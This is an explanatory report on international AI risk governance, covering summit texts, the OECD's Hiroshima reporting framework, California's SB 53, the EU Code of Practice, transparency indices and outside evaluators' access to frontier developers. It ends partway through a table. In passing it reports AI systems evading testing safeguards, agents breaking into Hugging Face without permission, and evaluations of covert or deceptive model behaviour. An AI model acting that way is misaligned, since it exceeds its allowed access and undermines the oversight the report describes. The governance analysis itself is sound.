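# Transparency, cooperation and accountability in international AI risk governance: what each requires in practice

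## The three principles and the texts that state them

International AI risk governance is the body of laws, promises, standards and institutions through which governments and companies try to manage the dangers of advanced AI across borders. Most of it concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. A handful of companies in a few countries build these models, but people use them nearly everywhere. A system can therefore harm residents of one state when only another state's regulator, or none at all, oversees it. The dangers that governments cite most often are misuse, such as for cyberattacks or making biological weapons, and loss of control, in which a system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot stop it.

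Since 2019, governments have repeatedly included transparency, cooperation and accountability in international texts. These principles are easy to agree to because each term can be read broadly or narrowly. The value of a particular promise depends on whether it specifies who must do what, and for whom.

### Who owes what to whom

Transparency means giving a named audience information it can use to judge a risk. A developer usually has to provide this information, though sometimes a government does, and what they have to provide depends on the audience. Suppose a company finds in testing that its new model can help an unskilled person break into a hospital's computers. The public can expect a statement that the model has reached a danger level and an outline of the safeguards, but not the instructions that produced the attack. A regulator can receive the full test results in confidence and,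 where the law allows, demand more. An independent evaluator, a person or organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims, needs access to the model itself, perhaps with the safeguards switched off. Another state needs a warning early enough to protect its own hospitals, and must decide whether to believe a foreign company or government whose premises it cannot enter. Because a developer can be open with one of these audiences and closed to the rest, a commitment to "transparency" that names no audience lets the developer choose whom to inform.

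Cooperation is joint action by states or companies on a shared risk, such as exchanging warnings, testing together or agreeing on methods. Each party has obligations to the others, and its willingness to cooperate tends to depend on theirs. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) is a typical case. The two governments agreed in October 2026 to share information on frontier AI risks and capabilities, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations between their AI institutes. Neither government judges the other's conduct, and the public may learn nothing, since governments often share information on the condition that the recipient does not pass it on.

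*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives the standard account of accountability. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, a regulator or a professional body. The consequences can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a public rebuke. They need only be possible, so an actor with a good record can be held to account without facing any.

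Disclosure alone falls well short of accountability. If the company in the example publishes a candid report about the hospital finding, it has supplied part of an explanation, but no reader can oblige it to answer a follow-up question, rule that its safeguards were inadequate, or impose consequences if they were. Bovens makes the same point about open government, where published information may help a forum do its work but doesn't guarantee that any forum will take it up. Customers, journalists and investors might count as a forum, since they can punish a company by leaving or by shaming it. Bovens takes such social pressure seriously but leaves open how far it counts as full accountability, because these groups often lack a clear power to judge or to sanction. Accountability can also exist with very little public transparency, as when a regulator questions and fines a company in private.

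### Laws, promises and standards

A principle can take effect through a binding law, a voluntary commitment or a technical standard, and the same wording has different force in each.

A binding law or treaty creates a duty, and breaking it has legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the Act requires risk assessment, documentation, traceability and human oversight for high-risk systems. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty, so its duties fall on states. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires the promiser to keep. It can still change behaviour, but there is usually no body to which the promiser must answer, and the promiser often decides whether it has kept its word.

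A technical standard specifies how to run a test, what to record and when to repeat it. It isn't binding until a law, a regulator or a contract requires people to follow it. Standards still matter for accountability, because the body reviewing a developer's conduct needs something to measure it against. Without an agreed method, whatever testing the developer did tends to count as adequate.

A voluntary arrangement can also become binding, which is one reason to take non-binding texts seriously. Companies first promised to publish safety frameworks (policies on which risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a stated danger level) without being legally required to, and in 2025 California's legislature made this mandatory for large developers.

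### From the OECD to Seoul

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019. Transparency and accountability are two of their five values, and ITU counts 47 adhering governments, made up of the OECD's 38 members and nine partners. These governments also undertook to cooperate with one another. They agreed that those who build and run AI systems should be accountable for them according to their roles, but did not settle to whom. UNESCO's member states, a far larger group, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. It covers many of the same topics and gives more space to audits and impact assessments. Neither text is binding, and both deal with AI in general, so they apply to software for sorting job applications as much as to frontier models.

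In 2023, the focus narrowed to the most advanced AI systems. Through the Hiroshima process, the G7 countries issued a code of conduct for developers of these systems, and later added a reporting framework. Days after the code was issued, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on frontier AI risk at Bletchley Park in England. They encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans for managing dangerous capabilities. Much of the later drafting uses qualifiers similar to "context-appropriate".

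The next summit was held in Seoul in May 2024. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed their dedication to international cooperation and dialogue on AI. In an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the same leaders endorsed coordination based on openness, transparency and reciprocity. Separately, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In the section on accountability, they committed to set up internal governance arrangements, assign roles and provide resources, so in Bovens's terms the actor and the forum are both inside the company. The companies also promised public transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the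 benefit.

The Statement of Intent produced an institutional result faster than the other Seoul texts. Six months later, government AI institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch a joint network. The network's mission statement, ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), cites the Statement as its foundation.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, drew more countries and split the earlier group. China and India signed its closing statement, but Britain and the United States refused. According to the copy from the newswire CNW (2025), the signatories noted the voluntary commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul and promised to continue work on AI transparency. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* quotes a British government spokesman, who said the text lacked "practical clarity on global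 governance" and dealt too lightly with national security.

### The Call for Control, September 2026

In September 2026, a group of leaders led by the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published an appeal about AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and accessed real-world systems without permission. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The appeal contains three requests, each addressed to a different audience.

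The leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified evaluators who have "sufficient access to assess risks". This is transparency towards both the public and evaluators. A company can adopt a test but cannot make it compulsory for itself, so a legislature would have to make the testing mandatory. The leaders did not specify which legislature should do this.

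The leaders want governments and regional organisations to provide common standards, shared reporting of serious safety incidents, and access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation for countries in every region. All three are forms of cooperation, and the incident reports would also make states more transparent to each other.

The request to UN member states comes closest to accountability. For now, they are asked only to explore founding an international institution based on existing mechanisms. It would set standards, enable verification (independent checks that a party is doing what it declared or promised) and convene states when models pass certain capability levels. Such a body could question states and perhaps judge their answers, but nothing in the request would let it impose consequences.

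The Finnish page of 21 September lists 22 leaders and ministers, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The appeal stayed open for endorsement, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among them. The leaders were asking others to act, but no company signed, even though companies would have to do the most.

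### The Paris Call, November 2026

Companies did sign the next text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Élysée published it on 9 November, the day President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers at the Élysée Palace and by video. The table below follows the full version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Some clauses require conduct that is not itself transparency, cooperation or accountability, such as installing a shutdown mechanism. The table places these clauses under accountability because a developer could later have to answer for that conduct.

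| Undertaking | Principle | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| All parties set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Cooperation | "building on existing frameworks" |
| They reinforce technical cooperation, with a part for the network of national AI institutes | Cooperation | they "recognize the role" that networks "can play" |
| They publish evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Transparency to the public | "non-sensitive" findings only; what the repository "could encompass" |
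| They comply strictly with safety standards, under official oversight and with third-party evaluation | Accountability | standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" |
| Policymakers clarify in law who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | Accountability | they "recognize the need" |
| Developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | Transparency, audience unnamed | none |
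| Developers support testing by qualified independent evaluators | Transparency to evaluators | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices" |
| Developers install mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Accountability (conduct) | operations "within their control" |
| Developers address the removal of safeguards from models | Accountability (conduct) | they "acknowledge" the risk, while preserving the benefits of open-weight development |
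| Developers run internal risk management, monitoring and reporting lines that protect researchers, with independent oversight | Accountability, mostly inside the company | they "recognize the importance"; "committed to working on" a governance structure |
| All parties align how they classify incidents and share timely information on serious ones | Cooperation, and transparency between states | they "recognize the value" |
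| They consider a new cooperation mechanism | Cooperation | "exploring whether" it would help |
| Policymakers offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Accountability | concerns about "systemic risks on reasonable grounds" |

The strength of each clause depends on its verb as well as its qualifiers. Signatories that "commit" promise an act that an outsider could later look for, while those that "recognize" or "acknowledge" something only state a view. The firmest clauses concern disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, compliance with national standards and channels for whistleblowers. Governments only recognized a need to address legal responsibility for large-scale damage, although this is the point on which an injured party would most want a commitment.

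The qualifier "non-sensitive" is hard to avoid because some test results would help an attacker, but no one is assigned to decide what is sensitive, so whoever holds the findings decides. The clause on outside testing has two such qualifiers, and "existing practices and arrangements" would let a developer that now gives evaluators little access continue to do so. In September the leaders had asked for "sufficient access" without any such limit. The duty to disclose capabilities and known risks has no qualifier, but it also doesn't specify an audience, format or date, and a developer could probably meet it with the documents it already publishes.

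The promise of strict compliance with safety standards, though it sounds like the strongest in the text, depends entirely on the standards in force where the developer operates. If a country's authorities have set demanding standards for frontier models, the promise repeats an existing legal duty, and if they haven't, the developer has nothing to comply with.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numerical parameters that make it work, so anyone can run the model and alter it. Abliteration, which the signatories name in their promise about the removal of safeguards, alters those parameters so that the model stops refusing harmful requests. The original developer can do little about this after release, which may be why the signatories, several of which are companies that publish open weights, acknowledged the risk but promised no particular remedy.

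The Paris Call leaves out three elements of the September appeal: compulsory testing before release, capability thresholds that would bring states together, and the idea of an international institution. In their place, the signatories added legal responsibility, whistleblowing and shutdown mechanisms. The Dutch and French copies list "verification" among the areas where results are urgent, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it from that list. The operative commitments do not contain the word.

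### Who signed

The official lists differ too. The Prime Minister of Canada's page of 9 November lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, with a note that the list is still growing. Early press reports used the same numbers. A day later the Government of the Netherlands listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Dutch list omits Sakana AI of Japan, the tenth company on the Canadian page, and neither government explains the difference. The Canadian page also lists four civil-society supporters, including LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation.

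The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussions, though. No Chinese developer is on either official list. The signatures of Britain, France and Japan are a gain because all three had stayed out of the September appeal, and Britain's is a change of course after its refusal in February 2025. But Germany and the European Commission, which had backed the September text, are missing from the Dutch list for November.

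### Does a broad text help?

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc pointed to the lack of shared limits on risk. The text supports the criticism, since the signatories set no deadlines, named no body to receive complaints and specified no consequences for breaking their promises. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, the Call has actors and some explanation, but it leaves the forum and the consequences to national law.

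Norwegian academics had said much the same about the September appeal. In *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026), Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, said the appeal contained no treaty, obligation or possibility of sanctions, and amounted to a promise to make rules. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, added that a prime minister's signature does not govern what an American company develops, but did not rule out that such appeals help in the long run.

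The case for starting with broad texts depends on what they lead to over time. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), argued that non-binding agreements are quicker to reach, require states to give up less sovereignty and suit subjects on which the parties are still learning. Frontier AI is such a subject, since developers and governments have yet to agree on how to measure many of the risks they would regulate. Companies can also join governments in a loose text, which they ordinarily cannot do in a treaty between states. There are precedents for loose commitments leading to firmer measures. The Seoul Statement of Intent led to a working network within half a year, and California turned a voluntary practice into law.

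These precedents support the broad approach more for cooperation than for accountability. The Seoul signatories could set up a network by agreeing among themselves, but accountability required a legislature with authority over the companies. The United States and China, the two states that matter most here, have not signed even the loosely worded Paris Call. This is the most serious problem for the Call's defenders, because vague wording is supposed to attract wide participation, and only nine governments joined in November.

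The table sets the main instruments against the three principles. None of them is legally binding.

| Instrument | Transparency | Cooperation | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Information for users and people affected | Governments to work together | Answerability according to role; no forum |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Transparency and explainability | Collaboration among states and other parties | Audits and impact assessments, for states to arrange |
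| Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | Public reports on capabilities and limitations | Sharing of information on risks and incidents | Published governance policies; no forum |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | "Context-appropriate", from developers | Shared understanding of frontier risks | Encouraged; no forum |
| Seoul texts (2024) | Published safety frameworks, with exceptions | Coordination on safety science, leading to a network of institutes | Internal to each company |
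| Call for Control (September 2026) | Safety protocols; access for evaluators | Common standards; shared incident reports | An international institution, to explore |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Disclosure; "non-sensitive" findings; testing "where appropriate" | Common evaluation framework; incident alerts | National oversight where standards exist; whistleblower channels |

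## What AI developers publish about risk

The Paris Call did not specify what a developer's disclosure should contain, but the G7, legislators in California and the European Union, and a group of academics have each listed what developers should tell the public. The lists differ in who, if anyone, checks the disclosures and in how useful the disclosures are to readers.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

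The list with the broadest international support is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the OECD runs for the G7. The OECD launched it in February 2025 to monitor the Hiroshima code of conduct, 11 voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, from identifying risks to reporting on them publicly. The first version of the form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven areas. They cover how an organisation identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it publishes about those systems, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it labels AI-generated content, what safety research it pays for, and what it does for wider goals such as digital literacy.

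All but one of the questions took free-text answers of any length. Organisations filled in the form online, which OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimated would take about three to four hours. They then ticked a box to confirm that their answers were accurate and truthful to the best of their knowledge, and the OECD put the answers on a public website.

On the page where it publishes the reports, the OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them beforehand and that the organisations alone are responsible for their accuracy. It adds that recognition under the HAIP brand does not endorse an organisation's practices or certify that it complies with the code. The OECD therefore publishes the reports without acting as a forum that judges the organisations' conduct.

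Nineteen organisations reported in time for the first publication in spring 2025, and 25 had reported by the end of the year. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as several Japanese telecoms companies, a few tiny consultancies and a South Korean preparatory school. Meta, xAI and Chinese developers did not report.

The OECD paper *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analyses 20 of these submissions. According to the summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, larger technology firms tended to consider risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies with consumer products published documents about their models, while those selling to other businesses disclosed information mainly through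 contracts, which the public cannot see. Watermarks and similar tools for tracing AI-generated content were still rare outside the larger firms. Because the submissions are self-reported, the analysis is better evidence of which practices companies consider respectable than of which they follow or which work.

### Why the first reports were hard to use

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, is the fullest outside assessment. It draws on the 24 reports available by late November 2025, 110 survey responses, and interviews with people who designed the framework, people working for developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), and members of civil society groups. The survey reached respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers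 come from people already interested in AI governance and do not represent the industry. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the study's contributors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. Even so, some of the study's most critical findings concern large developers.

The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Some answered as developers and others as deployers. A hospital comparing two suppliers could easily find that one described its ethics committee and the other described its testing of a single product.

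Checking the claims was harder still. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned or were trying out. They described red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would show whether it had worked. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the form, since many questions covered whether an organisation did something but not how. They also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail, despite having the staff to provide it, and referred readers to their own published documents.

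It was also unclear who the reports were for. About half the survey respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail, and business customers, who could use the reports to choose a supplier, were largely unfamiliar with it. Bogen and colleagues recommended that organisations name their intended readers and state in each report which parts an independent auditor had reviewed, when, and with what findings.

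Participants had strongly objected to ranking the reports, telling the OECD that this could penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part. The worry is reasonable in a voluntary scheme, since a company that admits a weakness would probably score below one that omits it. But without some means of comparison, a company with good practices gains little by describing them carefully. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may also resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices. Incentives were weak even for the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework, and fewer than half of them submitted a report.

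### One question, two answers

The first question on the form is how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". OpenAI and Anthropic published their answers on 15 April 2025.

According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company's safety framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks before it can deploy a model with a "High" capability score or further develop one with a "Critical" score. OpenAI also sorts risks by type, likelihood and impact, and compares them with set thresholds to decide whether they are acceptable, need mitigation or are unacceptable. The report lists eight areas of concern, ranging from help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks to uneven performance across groups of users.

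Anthropic answered with only one sentence, which directed readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on its website (Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025)). It answered most of the other questions the same way. Its report was 10 pages long, compared with 30 for OpenAI's and 60 for Microsoft's, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues.

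OpenAI's answer is the more useful of the two on its own because it specifies that one level of danger blocks release and a higher one blocks further development. But it doesn't state how capable a model must be to count as "High", who decides whether safeguards are sufficient, or how any actual model scored. Readers have to look for those details in OpenAI's other publications, much as with Anthropic.

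Linking to other pages saves duplication and can lead the reader to more detail, but Anthropic keeps revising those pages, a problem that a written answer avoids. By July 2026 the text of Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, where many of the links lead, differed from an earlier copy of the Hub. A reader who follows the links may no longer find what Anthropic told the G7 in April 2025.

Both companies answered "yes" to the only yes-or-no question, which asked whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. The answers are easy to compare, but they reveal almost nothing about which reports the companies read or what they changed as a result.

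### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised framework in Paris on 28 May 2026 and demonstrated it again on 2 June at its annual ministerial meeting. Organisations now state whether they are model developers, application developers or deployers, and focus on the questions relevant to that role (OECD (2026)). The new version also covers AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and lets organisations cite tools from an OECD catalogue. According to a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the sections are unchanged, but a mix of set choices and written answers has replaced the free text.

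These changes deal with the complaint about comparability. Whether they also make the reports more informative depends on the written part, because a ticked box for "we carry out red-teaming" has the same weakness as the two companies' "yes". The OECD still does not verify anything. Reporting companies also helped with the redesign. IT Brief Australia reported that Microsoft worked on it through an informal task force led by the OECD. The companies' involvement probably made the form more practical to fill in, but it also gave them some say in how much they would have to reveal.

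At the launch, 57 organisations had pledged to use the new version. By the end of November 2026 the OECD had listed 35 reports for the year, already more than in the whole first round. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported again. Amazon and Mistral AI had pledged to report but were not yet on the list. Many of the newcomers are small firms or users of AI, such as RATP, the Paris transport operator. Their reports fit the OECD's aim of wider participation but add little to what the public knows about frontier models.

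The day after the launch, the G7 digital ministers issued a declaration commending the revision and promising talks on making risk assessments easier to compare (G7, 2026). The OECD's next review is to draw on reports received by 1 September, but OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* still describes the review as forthcoming. Until the review is published, the evidence on how the framework performs comes from the first version.

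### What the law makes developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made some of this reporting mandatory from January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the state as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain powers to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar approaches.

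The European Union's AI Act binds every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market. Providers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply. The Code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models, those the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Signatories send most of what they write under that chapter to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models.

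| | California (SB 53) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public; reviewed yearly, with major changes published and justified within 30 days | Full version to the AI Office; public summary only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Report on a new model | Public by the day of release: intended uses and restrictions, plus, from large developers, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | Full report to the AI Office; public summary on the same condition as above |
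| Training data | Nothing required | Public summary of the content used, on an official template |
| Technical documentation | Nothing required | To the AI Office on request; a part of it to companies that build on the model |
| What the developer may withhold | Trade secrets and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security; it must describe and justify the cuts where it can | From public summaries, commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken the safeguards |

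The public therefore learns more about catastrophic risk from the Californian law and more about training data from the European one. The EU's AI Office can get much more information than the public, which helps with supervision but does not help researchers or hospitals, inside or outside the EU. Under SB 53, the Californian law, large developers also send the state's emergency services office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

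Documents that companies publish to comply with California law are available everywhere, so one state's law has improved the information available to people in other countries without any international agreement. The European documents also have uses beyond supervision. *MÖVE*, a German project, turned the Code's documentation requirements into a checklist for judging models that public bodies might adopt. As *MÖVE* (2026) explains, poor documentation shifts the burden of assessing risk from the model's developer to the institution that wants to use it.

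Neither law limits the level of risk that a published framework may allow. SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds, so a company with lax thresholds can comply by describing them accurately.

### Scoring companies from outside

Since 2023, academics at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure what companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many purposes. They define 100 indicators worth a point each, collect what each company has disclosed, score it and then let the company respond. Anthropic, for instance, earned the point for explaining how it acquires training data because the document it released with its Claude 4 models names the sources, including public web pages, paid contractors and users who had opted in (Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*).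 The scorers don't test whether the disclosures are true.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and scored 13. Seven submitted information themselves, and the researchers gathered it for the other six. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was just under 41.

That average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and some of the sharp fall since then comes from a change in method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers replaced many indicators in 2025 and made several stricter. Part of the rise in 2024 also came from a change in method, because companies could for the first time submit information they had never published. *MÖVE* suggests that developers may be releasing models faster than they can document them.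 This is plausible, but the averages cannot separate that effect from the change in indicators.

The companies' behavior is better evidence of a real decline. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Some also stopped disclosing information they had shared before. AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

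Many of the indicators cover matters such as data, labour and energy, so a low total does not necessarily mean that a company is silent about risk. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish the results of risk tests but explain too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers cannot tell whether a model is recalling answers it saw in training.

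The length of a Hiroshima report is a poor guide to how open a company is overall. Anthropic's report has a third as many pages as OpenAI's, but in the Index, Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed enough to score on all but two of the indicators where OpenAI scored, and on others where OpenAI did not.

### Public relations or commitments

One objection to this reporting is that companies will use it to look good. Bogen and colleagues warn that without an understanding of how companies carry out the practices they describe, readers and companies may come to see the reports as a public relations exercise. They found that some smaller developers had mixed real content with promotion. Companies choose whether to take part in the Hiroshima framework, what to include and how to phrase it, and no one corrects their reports, so even an honest company can be expected to write a flattering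 one.

Defenders reply first that writing the report helps companies internally. Several participants told the OECD that it had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. This is believable, particularly for smaller organisations that had never written their practices down. But the evidence comes from organisations that volunteered to report, and it concerns coordination. It does not show that any company made a model safer.

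Companies also sometimes publish evidence against themselves when they have committed to regular reports on a defined subject. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic commits to publishing Risk Reports, with some redactions. In the one released in August 2026, it disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors, over about eleven months (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). In the same report, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Someone still has to read such reports closely. Most press coverage led with the changed risk estimate, and the filter failure was in the fourth section.

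The other reply is that a published statement gives outsiders something to hold a company to later. This works only if the statement is specific enough to be broken. It would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken its 2025 promise to "sufficiently minimize" risks, since the company itself judges what is sufficient. It is even harder to hold a company to a link to a web page that changes. The Hiroshima form also has no consequence for a false answer. Under SB 53, by contrast, a large developer must follow the framework it has published and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines for violations.

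The law also seems to have made companies more precise. OpenAI later published a Frontier Governance Framework that it maps to both SB 53 and the EU Code. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines a systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Those figures closely follow SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and answer the question about "unreasonable risks" far more clearly than OpenAI's 2025 response to the OECD did. A regulator or journalist can now ask whether a particular model could cause harm on that scale, although the company still holds most of the test results needed to answer.

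## What outside evaluators and regulators are allowed to see

Readers can trust a developer's public report only as far as someone outside the company can check it. In a Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument using non-public material and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse for the survey to reveal much about risk. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

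A careful member of the public might have questioned the sample size. But finding a miscounted answer generally requires access to the answers, which companies rarely publish.

### What each level of access can test

Anyone with an account can query a released model, which is enough to test the claim that it refuses dangerous requests. One clear failure disproves the claim. A long run of refusals proves much less, because the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Testers also learn nothing this way about the models a company keeps for its own use.

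Evaluators need a version of a model with fewer safeguards to tell whether it is unable to do something or just refuses to. Preferably, they also see its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They can then test whether the model could help a novice make a weapon if its safeguards failed or a thief removed them. Some developers give evaluators versions that the public cannot use. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought.

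Even so, testing a model does not test the company's procedures for managing it. Apollo Research, another evaluation group, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend on these procedures, for example on whether monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to an alarm. Outside testers have usually received the finished model shortly before release. Apollo pointed out that such tests could not have caught the incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

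Evaluators need internal documents and logs to check claims about procedures. An evaluator could have tested Anthropic's bioweapon filters for weeks and found them sound without learning that they were not running on contractors' chats. Documents also let an evaluator compare a company's public statements with its internal ones. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of two, but conceded in the private version that the speed-up might plausibly be greater. METR recorded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that, for one review in early 2026, it received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The weakness of this level of access is that the company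 usually selects the documents, and staff may never have written down the fact that matters.

Interviews can fill some of those gaps. An evaluator can ask whether people follow a written procedure when a release is late, or which test they would have run with another month. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". But an employee can be mistaken or worried about their job, so the evaluator still needs logs to confirm what they say.

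Model internals are the numerical parameters of a model and the signals that pass through them as it runs. Researchers can use them to look for the computations behind an answer and to test whether the reasons a model gives for an answer are the ones that produced it. They may also need the parameters to repeat someone else's test exactly. The methods are young, so finding nothing wrong is weak evidence of safety. Internals also don't show how the company behaves. For example, an evaluator who had every parameter but no logs could miss that someone forgot to switch on a filter. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need internals as well as information about how the developer built and uses the model.

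### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access. Both companies also signed looser pledges to work with outside evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

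Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR had started work. Six METR employees now have desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Apollo is examining whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would detect it. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests measure behaviour such as deception. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire is studying model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

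The table describes three of the arrangements, based on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
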